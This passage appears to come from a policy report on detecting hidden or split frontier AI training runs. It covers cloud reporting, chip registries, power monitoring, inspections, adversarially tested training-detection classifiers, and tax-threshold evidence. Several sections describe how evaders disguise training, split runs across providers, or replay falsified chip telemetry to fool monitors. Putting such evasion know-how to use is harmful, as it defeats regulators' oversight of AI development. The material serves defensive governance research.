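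The central body then joins the records by customer. It adds up workloads that ran in sequence, and workloads that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. If the sum passes the legal threshold, or the combined speed is high enough to pass it soon, an inspector investigates further. Suppose a customer runs four jobs of 3 × 10²⁴ operations at four providers. Each provider sees a job well below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, but the joined records add up to 1.2 × 10²⁵.

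The method delays violators through its speed limit, which Seferis and Fist would set so that nobody below it could train a frontier model in less than three or four years. They accept that preventing such training is infeasible, and call a delay of that length "effectively safe" because the leading developers will have advanced further by then.

That is reasonable if the worry is a violator catching up with the frontier, but less reassuring if the worry is a particular dangerous ability. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, or 27 over three years. A delayed violator therefore still reaches the ability, and needs less compute to do so than it would have at the start.

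The speed limit would also flag many innocent customers. Performing 10²⁶ operations in three years requires about 10¹⁸ operations per second, or about 2,600 of the chips in the earlier example. A threshold of 10²⁵ would require only about 260. Seferis and Fist think false alarms are acceptable because so few companies can finance frontier training, but many companies can rent 260 chips.

### Testing the assumptions

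The weakest assumption seems to be that reports will be shared. Seferis and Fist regard sharing as technically easy, since providers already hold the data and could use customer numbers instead of names, but they acknowledge that the United States, the EU and China would have to coordinate. In the example with four jobs, a single provider outside the scheme would cut the visible total to 9 × 10²⁴, below the threshold. Kryś and colleagues wrote in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) that work on customer checks and workload monitoring was moving too slowly to address the risk of parallel splitting.

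Joining records by customer also requires knowing when two accounts belong to the same customer. Judging by the shell companies in the chip-smuggling cases, this will often be the hardest step. Even complete workload records will not help detect a split run if the central body lists its parts under different owners.

The providers need checking too. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose auditing how much computing capacity a provider supplies to its customers. They rate the idea as new, moderately effective and relatively invasive, but believe the American government could introduce it within about a year.

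Seferis and Fist make a good argument that masking can't bring a training workload back under a limit, because a customer can add misleading activity but can't remove the computation that training requires. The argument depends on the limits being crude. A large chatbot service also performs a huge number of operations at high speed, so it can exceed the same limits, and an inspector still has to work out which flagged workloads are training.

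Providers will therefore want a finer classifier to reduce the false alarms, but its mistakes accumulate across a split run. If each of four providers labels its own part correctly 95 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, the chance that all four are right is 81 per cent. One wrong label has the same effect as one missing provider. Experiments are needed to find out whether classifiers can reach 95 per cent on deliberately disguised workloads.

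The 18-month horizon depends on how fast the field is moving. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, uses a formula from Epoch AI for the longest training run worth starting, beyond which a later run with better chips, methods and funding would overtake it:

longest useful run = 1 / (growth rate of chip efficiency + growth rate of software efficiency + growth rate of spending)

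At today's rates, the answer is about four and a half months. Under a strict treaty that slowed all three, Rahman gets about two years. Successful regulation would therefore make violators more patient, so regulators would have to keep and link records over a longer period.

### Developers with their own chips

The method helps little when a developer provides its own compute and keeps the only records. Some of these developers use very large clusters. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, and xAI had a cluster of 100,000 by July 2024.

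*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes an accounting check that could help detect hidden training runs. It is hard to prove that a given chip was not training anything, because training and other AI work consist of the same basic arithmetic. The operator instead accounts for as much chip time as it can, until too little unexplained time remains for a violation. It can account for some of that time by letting an inspector re-run parts of a declared workload, and for some by showing that the connections between the chips were too slow for a large training run.

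The more chips an operator owns, the larger the share of their time it must account for. In a year, the 10,000 chips in the example could perform about 1.26 × 10²⁶ operations. To show that no hidden run of 10²⁵ operations took place, the operator must account for at least 92 per cent of their time. With 100,000 chips, it must account for more than 99 per cent. Chips also repeat some operations during ordinary training to save memory, so the operator's accounts never match the chips' activity exactly. This check is therefore least precise for the largest developers, which regulators worry about most. It would work much better for a mid-sized operator or under a rule with a higher threshold.

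### Many small sites

Spreading training over many small sites weakens any rule based on cluster size. Seferis and Fist acknowledged that their method would fail if separate jobs could train together while exchanging almost no data, but they doubted that such training would work at the frontier. Rahman is more worried, but relies on a simulation that goes well beyond the published experiments, the largest of which used 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about a twentieth of the EU threshold.

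Rahman also rated the possible countermeasures. The ratings are one researcher's judgements, not measurements.

| Countermeasure, as rated by Rahman | Against private evaders | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Registration based on memory | Medium | Medium | Low |
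| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

A chip registry would record each AI chip's owner, transfers and retirement. It is well suited to detecting split training runs, which are inefficient and so need more chips in total. Location checks would add a timed exchange of messages between the chip and a server in a known place. A chip could delay its reply and seem farther away, but it couldn't seem closer than it is, because no signal travels faster than light. A chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can therefore be at most 1,500 kilometres away.

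Avellar and Grunewald think these checks could use security features that chips already have. Rahman is less optimistic about chips already in use, because many lack the necessary firmware and would stay outside the system until they are retired. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking owners at short notice to send back randomly chosen chips. An owner that has secretly passed its chips on could not comply, and the method works on old hardware as well as new.

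The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superhuman AI, has drafted a treaty that would require registration of every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes adding clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Memory limits the size of the model that a site can hold, so the change should force an evader to use about five times as many sites. But 16 chips is a very low threshold (the American remote-access rule starts at about 760), and governments are unlikely to register clusters this small unless they have already agreed to something like MIRI's treaty.

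More sites also mean more people who might talk. If each person involved has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting the project, the chance that at least one of ten does so is about 10 per cent. With 300 people it is 95 per cent. This somewhat overstates the chance of a report, because a technician who thinks the machines are ordinary servers has nothing to report. Rewards may help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalty, and the Senate has passed a bill to create similar rewards for reporting chip smuggling. The EU's AI Act protects people who report violations. Rahman expects such programmes to achieve little against a state, since a foreign government can hardly reach or protect the people who know about the project.

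Investigators can also trace spending. Rahman proposes that authorities audit organisations suspected of undisclosed purchases of computing hardware. This is promising in market economies, where sellers keep their own records.

### Finding sites by electricity and inspection

Power companies have some experience of finding hidden equipment. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. The utility compared the power leaving its substations with the total on its customers' meters, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 per cent. Parshall estimates that each growing site used about as much power as 16 H100s with cooling. But the growers were bypassing their meters, so the case is weaker evidence that utilities could detect an operator that pays its bills.

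Among paying customers, Parshall would look for high consumption that hardly varies between day and night, which is unusual for a business. Electricity records would not reveal chips that share a meter with a much larger user or run on their own power supply. Using these records also raises privacy problems. In Sacramento, the utility gave police lists of households with high consumption, which led to a lawsuit.

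Parshall's answer to shared meters is random inspection. If inspectors visit a fraction f of all the places that could hide a site, and the evader has k sites, then

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

Large projects are easier to find than small ones. If there are 100 hidden sites, visiting 3 per cent of the candidates gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, but if there are only ten, inspectors would have to visit 26 per cent. Parshall calculates that a 95 per cent chance of finding a run of 10²⁶ operations within two years would take up to about 7,000 inspections a year in the United States, and that a run of 10²⁵ could take about 40,000. The American workplace-safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year, so a determined government could manage the first figure but would struggle with the second. Arms control offers no precedent on this scale, since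 the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear facilities 18 times a year.

These figures hold only if an inspector always recognises hidden chips, and would roughly double if inspectors missed them on half their visits to a hidden site. The fake equipment in the Super Micro case allegedly carried serial-number stickers, and one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the identity of everyone who meets them, look for tampered labels and confirm that the machines run.

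## Experiments on recognising disguised training from chip signals

An inspector who has found every chip and confirmed that it runs still doesn't know what the chips are computing. The owner's code would reveal this, but inspecting code raises legal and commercial objections. Researchers have therefore tried to infer the type of work from physical readings such as power draw and temperature. A 2022 classifier that Heim and colleagues cite was 95 per cent accurate on AI workloads of ten different designs, but nobody had disguised the workloads. Experiments published since June 2026 test classifiers against people who try to fool them.

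### Why training leaves a trace

When a model answers a user, its chips run text through the model in one direction, which engineers call a forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how much each weight contributed to the model's error, followed by an update to the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training uses about three times as much energy as running the model on the same amount of text. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, argue that no disguise can remove this extra energy use. An evader can spread it over time or reduce it by training less.

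A monitor can't turn this into a simple energy test, because it can't see how much text the chips are processing. Chips that train slowly may use no more energy than chips that answer users quickly. Rahman and Tajdari also tried a fixed rule based on how much arithmetic a chip does for each byte it moves to or from memory. Of 286 set-ups that involved no training, 101 fell within the range typical of training. A classifier therefore has to look at how the readings change over time.

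According to Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, the weight update seems to be the easiest part of training to recognise. They expect memory speed to limit the chip during this step, and its power draw briefly dips. In large clusters, all the chips compute and then exchange results in a cycle that repeats about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, use published estimates that power falls by about 30 per cent during each exchange. An electricity meter for a whole site might detect these drops.

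*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests looking for repeated changes to a model's weights in memory, another sign of training, and rates the feasibility of this as medium. Numerical precision is a less promising sign because some developers have trained large models at low precision, though people sometimes assume that training needs higher precision than inference.

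### Building and testing a classifier

To build a classifier, researchers run known workloads, record the readings and cut each recording into short windows. They reduce each window to a list of figures, such as its average power, how much the power varied and how regularly it rose and fell. They then train the classifier on these labelled examples. Both of the main experiments used random forests, which are collections of decision trees that are each trained on a random part of the data and vote on the answer. The classifier first checks whether a window shows AI work and, if so, whether that work is training.

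A classifier can score well just by recognising recordings it was fitted on, so the value of a test depends on which data the researchers hold back. Rahman and Tajdari never divided the windows of one run between fitting and testing. A harder test is to hold back all the data from one chip model. Another is to hold back every example of one kind of disguise, and to repeat this for each kind in turn. This measures how well the classifier handles disguises it wasn't fitted on, as a regulator would need it to when an evader invents a new one.

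### Five rounds of monitor against evader

Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia chips provide as standard, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. They took each reading once a second, which did not measurably slow the chips. None of the readings exposes a customer's code or data. They did 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop chip to data-centre hardware. Of these, 867 were training runs, of which 421 were disguised in some way.

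The classifier labelled 98.2 per cent of windows correctly. It identified 98.9 per cent of training windows (its sensitivity) and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the others (its false-positive rate). Of the windows it flagged, 97.4 per cent were training (its precision). After learning from eight of the nine chip models, it was more than 99 per cent accurate on the ninth. It was much less reliable after learning from only one model, especially when that model was a consumer chip and the test used data-centre chips.

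The overall figures include disguises that were already among the classifier's examples from other runs. To test it against new ones, Rahman and Tajdari acted as both evader and regulator over five rounds. In each round they devised disguises aimed at the current classifier's weaknesses, then refitted the classifier with those disguises among its examples, ending up with 20 kinds of disguise. The refitted classifier detected every disguise that had been among its examples, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they always refitted it after devising the disguises. A real evader can wait until the regulator has chosen its classifier before devising a disguise, and the regulator may never get an example of that disguise to learn from.

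The results on withheld disguises are therefore more informative. The classifier caught 95.2 per cent of them on average, or 92.2 per cent when the average includes disguises by evaders who had studied the classifier. (Gargiulo and Kulp quote the second average as 98.2 per cent, which is the overall accuracy.) The informed evaders appeared in the fifth round, and at first the most successful escaped detection 94 per cent of the time. After Rahman and Tajdari refitted the classifier with other disguises from that round, it caught between 43 and 87 per cent of those it had not seen.

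Averages like these overstate the defender's strength, because an evader would choose the disguise that works best. Five of the 20 kinds had detection rates below 90 per cent. Against those five, the classifier would fall short of the 95 per cent accuracy assumed in the earlier example of a run split between four providers.

The classifier did best against the four kinds of disguise that involved several chips at once, catching at least 99.6 per cent of each. Chips that train together exchange a lot of data, which gives the classifier more signals to detect. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that defenders have a structural advantage, especially when several chips are involved, the case that matters most for frontier training. They may well be right, but none of the four kinds of disguise was designed by an evader who had studied the classifier.

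### A power probe outside the chip

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the cables that supply power to a single Nvidia H200 chip. The probe measures current from the outside, so its readings never pass through the operator's software. They recorded 930 ordinary five-second traces, covering 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI activity, at about ten million samples a second. Their classifier was 97 per cent accurate on AI models that were not in its training data. Accuracy was still about 95 per cent with 256 times fewer samples, so a cheaper instrument might be enough.

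They then recorded another 680 traces, using four kinds of disguise on each of the 17 models. One kind was much harder to catch than the others, so they added a rule that can overrule the classifier when it detects the power dip of a weight update. The ranges below mainly reflect differences between AI models.

| What Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier had seen | Detection of the three easier disguises | Detection of the hardest disguise | The same, with the extra rule |
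|---|---|---|---|
| No disguises | 74–100% | 30–74% | 90–100% |
| The other three disguises | 99–100% | 48–88% | 98–100% |
| All four disguises, but not the AI model in the test | 100% | 86–100% | 100% |

Training the classifier on some disguises helped it recognise others. The last column is a weaker test of unfamiliar disguises than it appears, because Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule specifically to catch the hardest disguise. They also tuned the rule to cause no new false alarms in their own ordinary recordings. When they tuned it on only some of those recordings and tested it on the rest, it caused some new false alarms.

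The disguises cut training speed by 28 to 69 per cent compared with ordinary full-model training, so a run would take about 1.4 to 3.3 times as long on the same chips. A developer racing its rivals might find this worse than complying with a reporting duty, and making up the lost time would take more chips, which are hard to hide. The slowdown is a much weaker deterrent if the alternative is a ban on the training run.

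### Why most alarms could be false

Precision was 97.4 per cent in Rahman and Tajdari's experiment, but precision depends on how common training is among the cases that the monitor checks. Training made up well over half of the runs in the experiment. Hidden training may be rare at a site that has declared only inference, so precision could be lower there.

Suppose a regulator checks 10,000 cases, of which 100 are really training. With a sensitivity of 98.9 per cent, the classifier catches about 99 of them. It also wrongly flags 3.06 per cent of the other 9,900, which is about 303 cases. Only 99 of the 402 alarms are right, or about 25 per cent. In general, if b is the share of cases that are really training,

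share of alarms that are right = sensitivity × b / (sensitivity × b + false-positive rate × (1 − b))

Alarms would be right 78 per cent of the time if one case in ten were training, but only 3 per cent of the time if one in a thousand were.

A good disguise makes alarms less reliable and their absence less reassuring. At a sensitivity of 43 per cent, only 12 per cent of alarms in the example are correct, and the classifier misses 57 of the 100 training cases. An unflagged case still has a 0.6 per cent chance of being training, not much lower than the 1 per cent before the check. With the original sensitivity, that chance would be about 0.01 per cent.

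Under continuous monitoring, a chip doing no training would set off about 88 alarms a day at this false-positive rate, because a day contains 2,880 half-minute windows. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier outputs a probability of training, so its user can choose how high that probability must be to trigger an alarm. They expect a regulator looking for secret training to set a low threshold and a cloud provider to set a higher one, to avoid bothering customers. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but lets more training go undetected.

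### Watching for longer and following up

Repeated alarms are much stronger evidence than a single one if their errors are independent. In the example, requiring two alarms would raise the share that are correct from 25 to 91 per cent. But errors in windows from the same job are not independent, because an innocent job that looks like training in one window will probably look like it in the next. Rahman and Tajdari got almost the same accuracy with 15-second windows as with 120-second ones, which suggests that watching the same readings for longer adds little.

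Kimpson and colleagues allowed for this problem in a simulation of a data centre's electricity meter. Their detector tracks the once-a-second rhythm of training even as that rhythm speeds up or slows down, scores each five-minute window, and accumulates the evidence across windows. They kept each run's typical rhythm fixed for a day so that its windows would resemble each other, as real ones do. They also set the test to raise false alarms in at most about 0.1 per cent of innocent runs.

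The best disguise in the experiments hid training in up to 73 per cent of single windows, but the detector still caught 44 per cent of these runs within an hour and 87 per cent within a day. At those rates, if one run in a hundred were training, about 90 per cent of alarms would be right. Waiting longer would not have caught most of the remaining runs, because the evidence against them did not build up over time.

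The results come from simulated data, and the researchers had no measurements from a real data centre to check their model of inference against. Their detector also recognises a rhythm regardless of its cause, and processing a large batch of requests or a chip's own power management can produce a similar one. The researchers suggest that the verifier keep a list of known harmless rhythms for each site, as physicists do when searching for gravitational waves.

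Follow-up checks can help more than extra monitoring because they bring in different evidence, such as the operator's records or a repeat of the declared job. Suppose an inquiry reaches the right conclusion 95 per cent of the time. If inspectors looked into all 402 alarms in the example, they would confirm 94 real cases and wrongly confirm 15 innocent ones, so 86 per cent of their confirmations would be correct. Inspectors could manage 402 inquiries for 10,000 cases, but not 88 per chip per day. The monitor therefore has to combine its windows before anyone opens an inquiry.

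Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, likewise treats an alarm as the start of an inquiry, comparing it to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which inspectors must investigate but which does not prove a violation. Kimpson's detector learns only what an operator's declared work looks like and flags everything else, so the verifier does not have to predict how someone might disguise training. An alarm means only that the chip is doing something undeclared, which could be harmless.

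On one H200 chip, this detector flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the windows that contained hidden training. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was active for only about half an hour of that time. The false-alarm rate on a busy machine could be much higher. Kimpson's disguises also did not adapt to the detector or include the kind that had been hardest to catch in the earlier experiments.

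The detector's accuracy depends on the quality of its recordings of the declared work, which the verifier has to make on the operator's own chips. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings, the alarm was on for 99.97 per cent of the chip's idle time. Kimpson calls this a loud failure, since the verifier would notice it and could correct the recordings. If the operator manages to train during the recording, the detector may learn to treat training as normal and raise no alarm, so the verifier would not notice the failure.

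Kimpson recommends that the verifier control the recording sessions and spread them over several days. The verifier should also periodically run known training to check that the detector still works. This training has to closely resemble the declared work, because a damaged detector may still catch obvious training but miss disguised training.

### Measurements the operator cannot rewrite

Rahman and Tajdari's results depend on the readings being genuine. That is a reasonable assumption when a cloud provider monitors a customer, who cannot rewrite the provider's readings. But when a company owns its chips, its own software reads the sensors. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that such a company could report readings it never took, or replay old ones from permitted work. Improving the classifier would not solve this, because its input would still be false.

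Rahman and Tajdari list three guarantees that protected measurement would need. The owner must not be able to alter the readings between the sensor and the monitoring program. The hardware must sign the readings with a built-in key and show that they are fresh, so nobody can substitute or replay them. The verifier must be able to confirm that the monitoring program is the approved one, since the owner could otherwise install a version that labels everything as inference.

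*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) compares hardware-attested evidence to a flight recorder and a self-report to a logbook. In hardware attestation, a machine signs evidence about its own state, and a separate verifier checks it against known good values before anyone relies on it. A self-report has no such independent check. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) similarly expects the verifier to establish that the monitored party could not have tampered with the evidence. It leaves undeclared chips to other methods, as any system of protected sensors must.

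Nvidia's H100 has a secure area on the chip, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that using such areas to verify AI workloads for governance still requires research and development. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores what a verifier could learn without trusting the chip or the computer around it. The method times computations and memory access, which other activity on the chip affects. These timings can give some indication of how heavily someone is using the chip, but regulators want more information than that.

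An external probe is closer to being usable, but Gargiulo and Kulp expect that it would need physical access, protection against tampering and probably continuous on-site monitoring. It also measures only one quantity. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that power readings alone only weakly limit the total amount of computation that could be hidden. A probe might therefore show that a company is training a model without showing whether the run has passed 10²⁵ operations.

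Combining a chip's own power readings with external measurements may be the best approach. Rahman and Tajdari compared a desktop chip's readings with those of a meter at the wall socket for 49 workloads. The readings generally rose and fell together, but some disguises caused extra activity elsewhere in the computer, which only the wall meter registered. An operator that falsified the chip's readings would also have to make them agree with a meter it did not control.

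### Small tests and home-made evaders

Rahman and Tajdari used single machines with up to eight chips, while Gargiulo and Kulp used one chip, as did Kimpson. The company Amodo Design hosted the hardware for both probe experiments, so those two are not fully independent of each other. Nobody in these experiments measured a frontier training run, which may be easier to recognise than a small one because its chips have to exchange so much data. All the chips came from Nvidia, so the results may not apply to chips from Google, Amazon or Huawei.

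Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their innocent workloads also left out common activities, such as serving many users at once and routine data processing. This makes the false-positive rate the least certain of their main figures, and the base-rate calculation depends heavily on it. If the false-positive rate were 1 per cent instead of 3.06 per cent, half of the alarms in the example would be correct, but if it were 10 per cent, only 9 per cent of them would be.

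In each experiment, the researchers who built the monitor also wrote the evaders. They tried seriously to defeat it, but Rahman and Tajdari's whole experiment took about 117 chip-hours, and a company trying to hide a frontier model could devote far more resources to its disguise. Rahman and Tajdari also note that an evader with deeper control over the chip's software might do better than theirs. A regulator could get a more realistic estimate of how well the monitor detects disguised training by paying independent teams for every disguise that works, under rules that keep those disguises confidential until the monitor has improved.

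Rahman and Tajdari invite other researchers to attack their classifier and publish the results. Publication has already exposed one serious problem with another detector. Gargiulo and Kulp had released two versions of it, one fitted only to ordinary work and one also fitted to disguised training, and Kimpson tested both on new recordings. The version fitted to disguised training caught all three runs of one type of hidden training, but it also flagged every window of ordinary prompt-reading, when a model processes a user's request before answering. The other version flagged only 2.4 per cent of prompt-reading but missed one of the hidden runs completely.

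Kimpson used a much smaller AI model and somewhat different measuring equipment, so this was a hard test. A regulator would face the same kind of change at each new site. A reader could not have predicted either failure from the published scores.

The fifth round of Rahman and Tajdari's experiment is the best evidence for keeping some details private. They call an evader obtaining the regulator's classifier a "disaster scenario", and a regulator that used a published classifier unchanged would give every evader that advantage. The regulator could instead publish the method, the error rates and a set of test recordings, in line with economic theory on secret detection rules. It would then fit the classifier it uses in practice to additional private recordings, and refit it regularly.

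The detection rates of 43 to 87 per cent are a rough guide to how well this would work, because the evaders had studied an earlier version of the classifier than the one used to detect them. Refitting the classifier recovered much of the detection rate it had lost, but in the worst case it still missed more than half of the hidden training.

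## What tax and cash reporting show about thresholds and audits

Taxpayers have their own money at stake, unlike the evaders in the chip experiments. Tax records show how often taxpayers report a figure just on the favourable side of a threshold, a pattern economists call bunching.

### Measuring what a threshold changes

Researchers can't observe what taxpayers would have reported without a threshold, so they estimate it. They sort the reported figures into narrow bins and count the taxpayers in each. Far from the threshold, the counts usually rise or fall smoothly, so they fit a curve to those bins and extend it across the range near the threshold. If more taxpayers fall just below the threshold than the curve predicts, and fewer just above it, some probably reported lower figures than they would have without the threshold.

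The excess also indicates how far firms moved to get below the threshold. Suppose each bin covers €60,000 of revenue, the curve predicts 100 firms per bin, and the bins just below the threshold hold 150 more firms than predicted. Those 150 firms would have filled one and a half bins above the threshold, so the estimated response is about €90,000 of revenue.

The result depends on the curve, which is only an estimate. In *Tax Avoidance in Firms*, Bauer and Rotemberg (2018) checked theirs using a 1997 reform in France, which temporarily raised profit taxes by 15 per cent for firms with a turnover above 50 million francs. Bauer and Rotemberg estimated the amount of avoidance once from firms far from the threshold and once from the distribution before the reform, and got similar results. A compute regulator could also use figures from before its law existed, but training budgets change so quickly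 that those figures would soon be out of date.

### Kinks and notches

A kink in a tax schedule is an income at which the rate on each additional dollar changes, while a notch is one at which the total bill jumps. *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?* (Saez, 2010) looked for bunching of reported incomes at the kinks in the American income tax. The Earned Income Tax Credit pays low earners more as their earnings rise, up to a maximum, and Saez found clear bunching at the kink where the credit reaches that maximum, but only among the self-employed. Employers report their employees' wages to the tax authority, whereas self-employed people have more freedom to choose the figure they report, and Saez showed that a simple model of evasion could explain the pattern. Saez also found bunching at the income where people start to owe tax, but not at any other kink.

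Developers that calculate their own training compute are in a similar position to the self-employed. But a compute threshold is a notch, because all the duties begin at once, and notches give people a much stronger reason to stay below the line. Suppose people who earn up to 100,000 pay 5 per cent of their whole income in tax, and people who earn more pay 10 per cent of their whole income. Someone who earns 100,000 keeps 95,000, while someone who earns 101,000 keeps 90,900. Nobody gains by reporting an income between 100,000 and about 105,600.

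*Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities* (Kleven and Waseem, 2013) studied notches in Pakistan's income tax, which are thresholds where earning slightly more leaves a taxpayer with less after tax. It found large, sharp bunching just below the notches, but most taxpayers in the ranges just above, where earning less would have left them with more money, did not respond. Some may not have known about the notch, and others may have found it too difficult to change their income. Frontier developers have lawyers who read the rules, so a larger share of them would probably notice a threshold, but they may still find it costly to change a training run.

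Kleven and Waseem also concluded that people's underlying sensitivity to tax was modest, and that the notches produced large responses because the incentive was so strong. Similarly, many developers might stay just below a compute threshold even if each additional duty bothered them only slightly, which is another reason to phase the duties in.

### Spanish firms avoiding closer monitoring

In 1995 Spain's tax authority set up a special unit to monitor firms with annual revenue above €6 million. Firms on both sides of this line face the same tax rates and file the same paperwork, but the unit has more auditors per firm, and they are better qualified. The line is a closer parallel to a compute threshold than a tax bracket is, because crossing it brings more scrutiny.

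*Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez 2015, a working paper published as a journal article in 2018) uses 285,570 sets of annual accounts from 1995 to 2007, all from firms reporting revenue between €3 million and €9 million. Firms near the threshold reported an average of about €94,000 less than they otherwise would have, or 1.6 per cent of their revenue. That average includes firms that didn't react to the threshold. Those that did reported between €276,000 and €520,000 less, or 4.6 to 8.7 per cent. Reductions of that size would fall well within the 30 per cent margin of error that the European Commission allows in compute estimates.

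A firm can report less revenue by hiding sales or by selling less. To distinguish the two, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez compared firms' spending on materials and wages, as shares of reported revenue, on each side of the threshold. Their model predicts that if firms cut production, both shares will be lower just below the threshold than just above it, because the firms that shrink are more productive than other firms with similar revenue and need less of both inputs. If firms only hide sales, both shares will be higher just below the threshold. For example, a firm that buys €4.2 million of materials and sells €6.3 million of goods has a materials share of 67 per cent. If it reports sales of only €5.9 million, the share rises to 71 per cent.

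Firms just below the threshold reported a higher materials share but a lower wage share. A real cut in business alone cannot explain this pattern. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2017) show in an appendix that the pattern fits firms that hide sales, exaggerate purchases to claim more deductions, and conceal part of their wage bill to avoid payroll tax. The evidence is indirect, since nobody audited these firms for the study.

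A compute regulator could make similar comparisons. If a developer reports a total just below the threshold but uses much more electricity per reported operation than its peers, the regulator has good reason to ask why.

Some Spanish firms may instead have split into several legal entities, a practice Spain's tax agency has documented. This could explain why the bunching was spread over a range below the line, although the spread could also be because firms can't report part of a large sale. The line applies to a single legal entity or to a group that files its taxes jointly, so a small company can stay outside the special unit even if it belongs to a large corporate group. This supports counting affiliates together in compute rules, although the study did not measure how many firms had split.

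The average response also varied by industry. It was between €110,000 and €150,000 in sectors such as metal manufacturing, where firms sell less than 10 per cent of their output to consumers, but only €60,000 to €70,000 among retailers, restaurants and hotels. Auditors can check a seller's accounts against its business customers' records, whereas consumers rarely keep receipts. Extra auditors therefore worry a manufacturer more than a restaurant, even though the restaurant may be hiding more. A developer that owns its chips and keeps the only records is more like the restaurant. If such developers show no sign of avoiding a threshold, they may not expect an inspector to find anything.

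Companies below a separate revenue limit paid a corporate tax rate five percentage points lower, but firms did not bunch below that limit. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez take this as evidence that many firms saw monitoring by the special unit as very costly. However, the lower rate applied only to the first €90,000 of profit, or €120,000 from 2005, so it saved a company at most about €6,000 a year, and firms may have ignored it because the saving was so small.

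There was a modest spike at €4.75 million, the revenue limit in the rule on private audits. A firm must pay for a private audit if it exceeds two of three limits, on revenue, assets and staff, for two years in a row. The spike may have been smaller because a firm that exceeds the other two limits gains little by keeping its revenue down. That would be a reason to use several measures in compute rules too. But a private audit cost only about €10,000 to €30,000, so firms also had less reason to avoid one.

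The special unit's threshold stayed at €6 million throughout the study period. Economic growth pushed more firms over it, and their number rose from 11,107 in 1995 to 34,923 in 2007, while the unit's staff hardly grew. If the number of models above the EU's threshold grows as Kumar and Manning forecast, the AI Office could face the same problem.

### Too few developers for a curve

The Spanish method needs thousands of reports, and frontier AI will not produce that many. Suppose that without gaming, about five models a year would fall just below a compute threshold. If four more developers lower their totals to get just below it, the regulator sees nine. Nine or more would also appear by chance in 7 per cent of years without gaming, so the count alone is weak evidence of gaming. If the regulator expected 500 and saw 900, chance would not plausibly explain the difference.

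More years of data would help less in compute governance than in tax research. The Spanish threshold and the surrounding economy changed slowly, whereas frontier training budgets can grow several-fold from one model to the next. Compute totals are also harder to compare than amounts in euros, because two honest developers can report different totals for similar runs if they disagree about what to include. Firms file a tax return every year, so an auditor can learn from one return what to check in the next, but a developer may train only a few large models before it changes its methods completely.

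The absence of visible bunching would therefore be very weak evidence that developers weren't gaming a threshold. There are so few developers that a regulator doesn't need a statistical test. It can ask every developer that reports a total between, say, half the threshold and the threshold itself to explain its calculation, and audit some of them at random. Bunching studies may be more useful for cloud customers, who are far more numerous. Regulators could at least infer from a cluster of rentals just below a reporting limit that the limit was affecting behaviour.

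### Income that somebody else reports

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) analysed a Danish experiment that measured evasion more directly. The tax authority selected a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers, thoroughly audited a random half and left the other half unaudited. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves.

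The working-paper version, *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, puts the evasion rate at 0.3 per cent for income that a third party, such as an employer or bank, also reported to the tax authority, and at 37 per cent for income that only the taxpayer reported. Overall evasion was low because third parties reported 95 per cent of all income. At these rates, for every 100 kroner of income, taxpayers would hide about 0.3 kroner of the 95 that third parties reported and 1.9 kroner of the other five. Almost nine tenths of the evasion would therefore come from income that only the taxpayer reported.

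*Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, a summary by the American economic research organisation NBER, reports the researchers' conclusion that evasion is low in rich countries mainly because third-party reports make cheating difficult, and less because people are morally reluctant to cheat. The tax authority chose at random whom to audit, but it did not randomly assign kinds of income. People who are willing to cheat may prefer work that leaves fewer records, so part of the gap between 0.3 and 37 per cent could come from differences between people rather than from the effect of the reports.

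Kleven and colleagues (2010) also found that people who had been audited reported substantially more of their own income the next year. The letters raised reported income too, and had a larger effect when they stated a higher chance of an audit. This is good evidence for announcing an audit rate in advance, as the theory of inspection games recommends.

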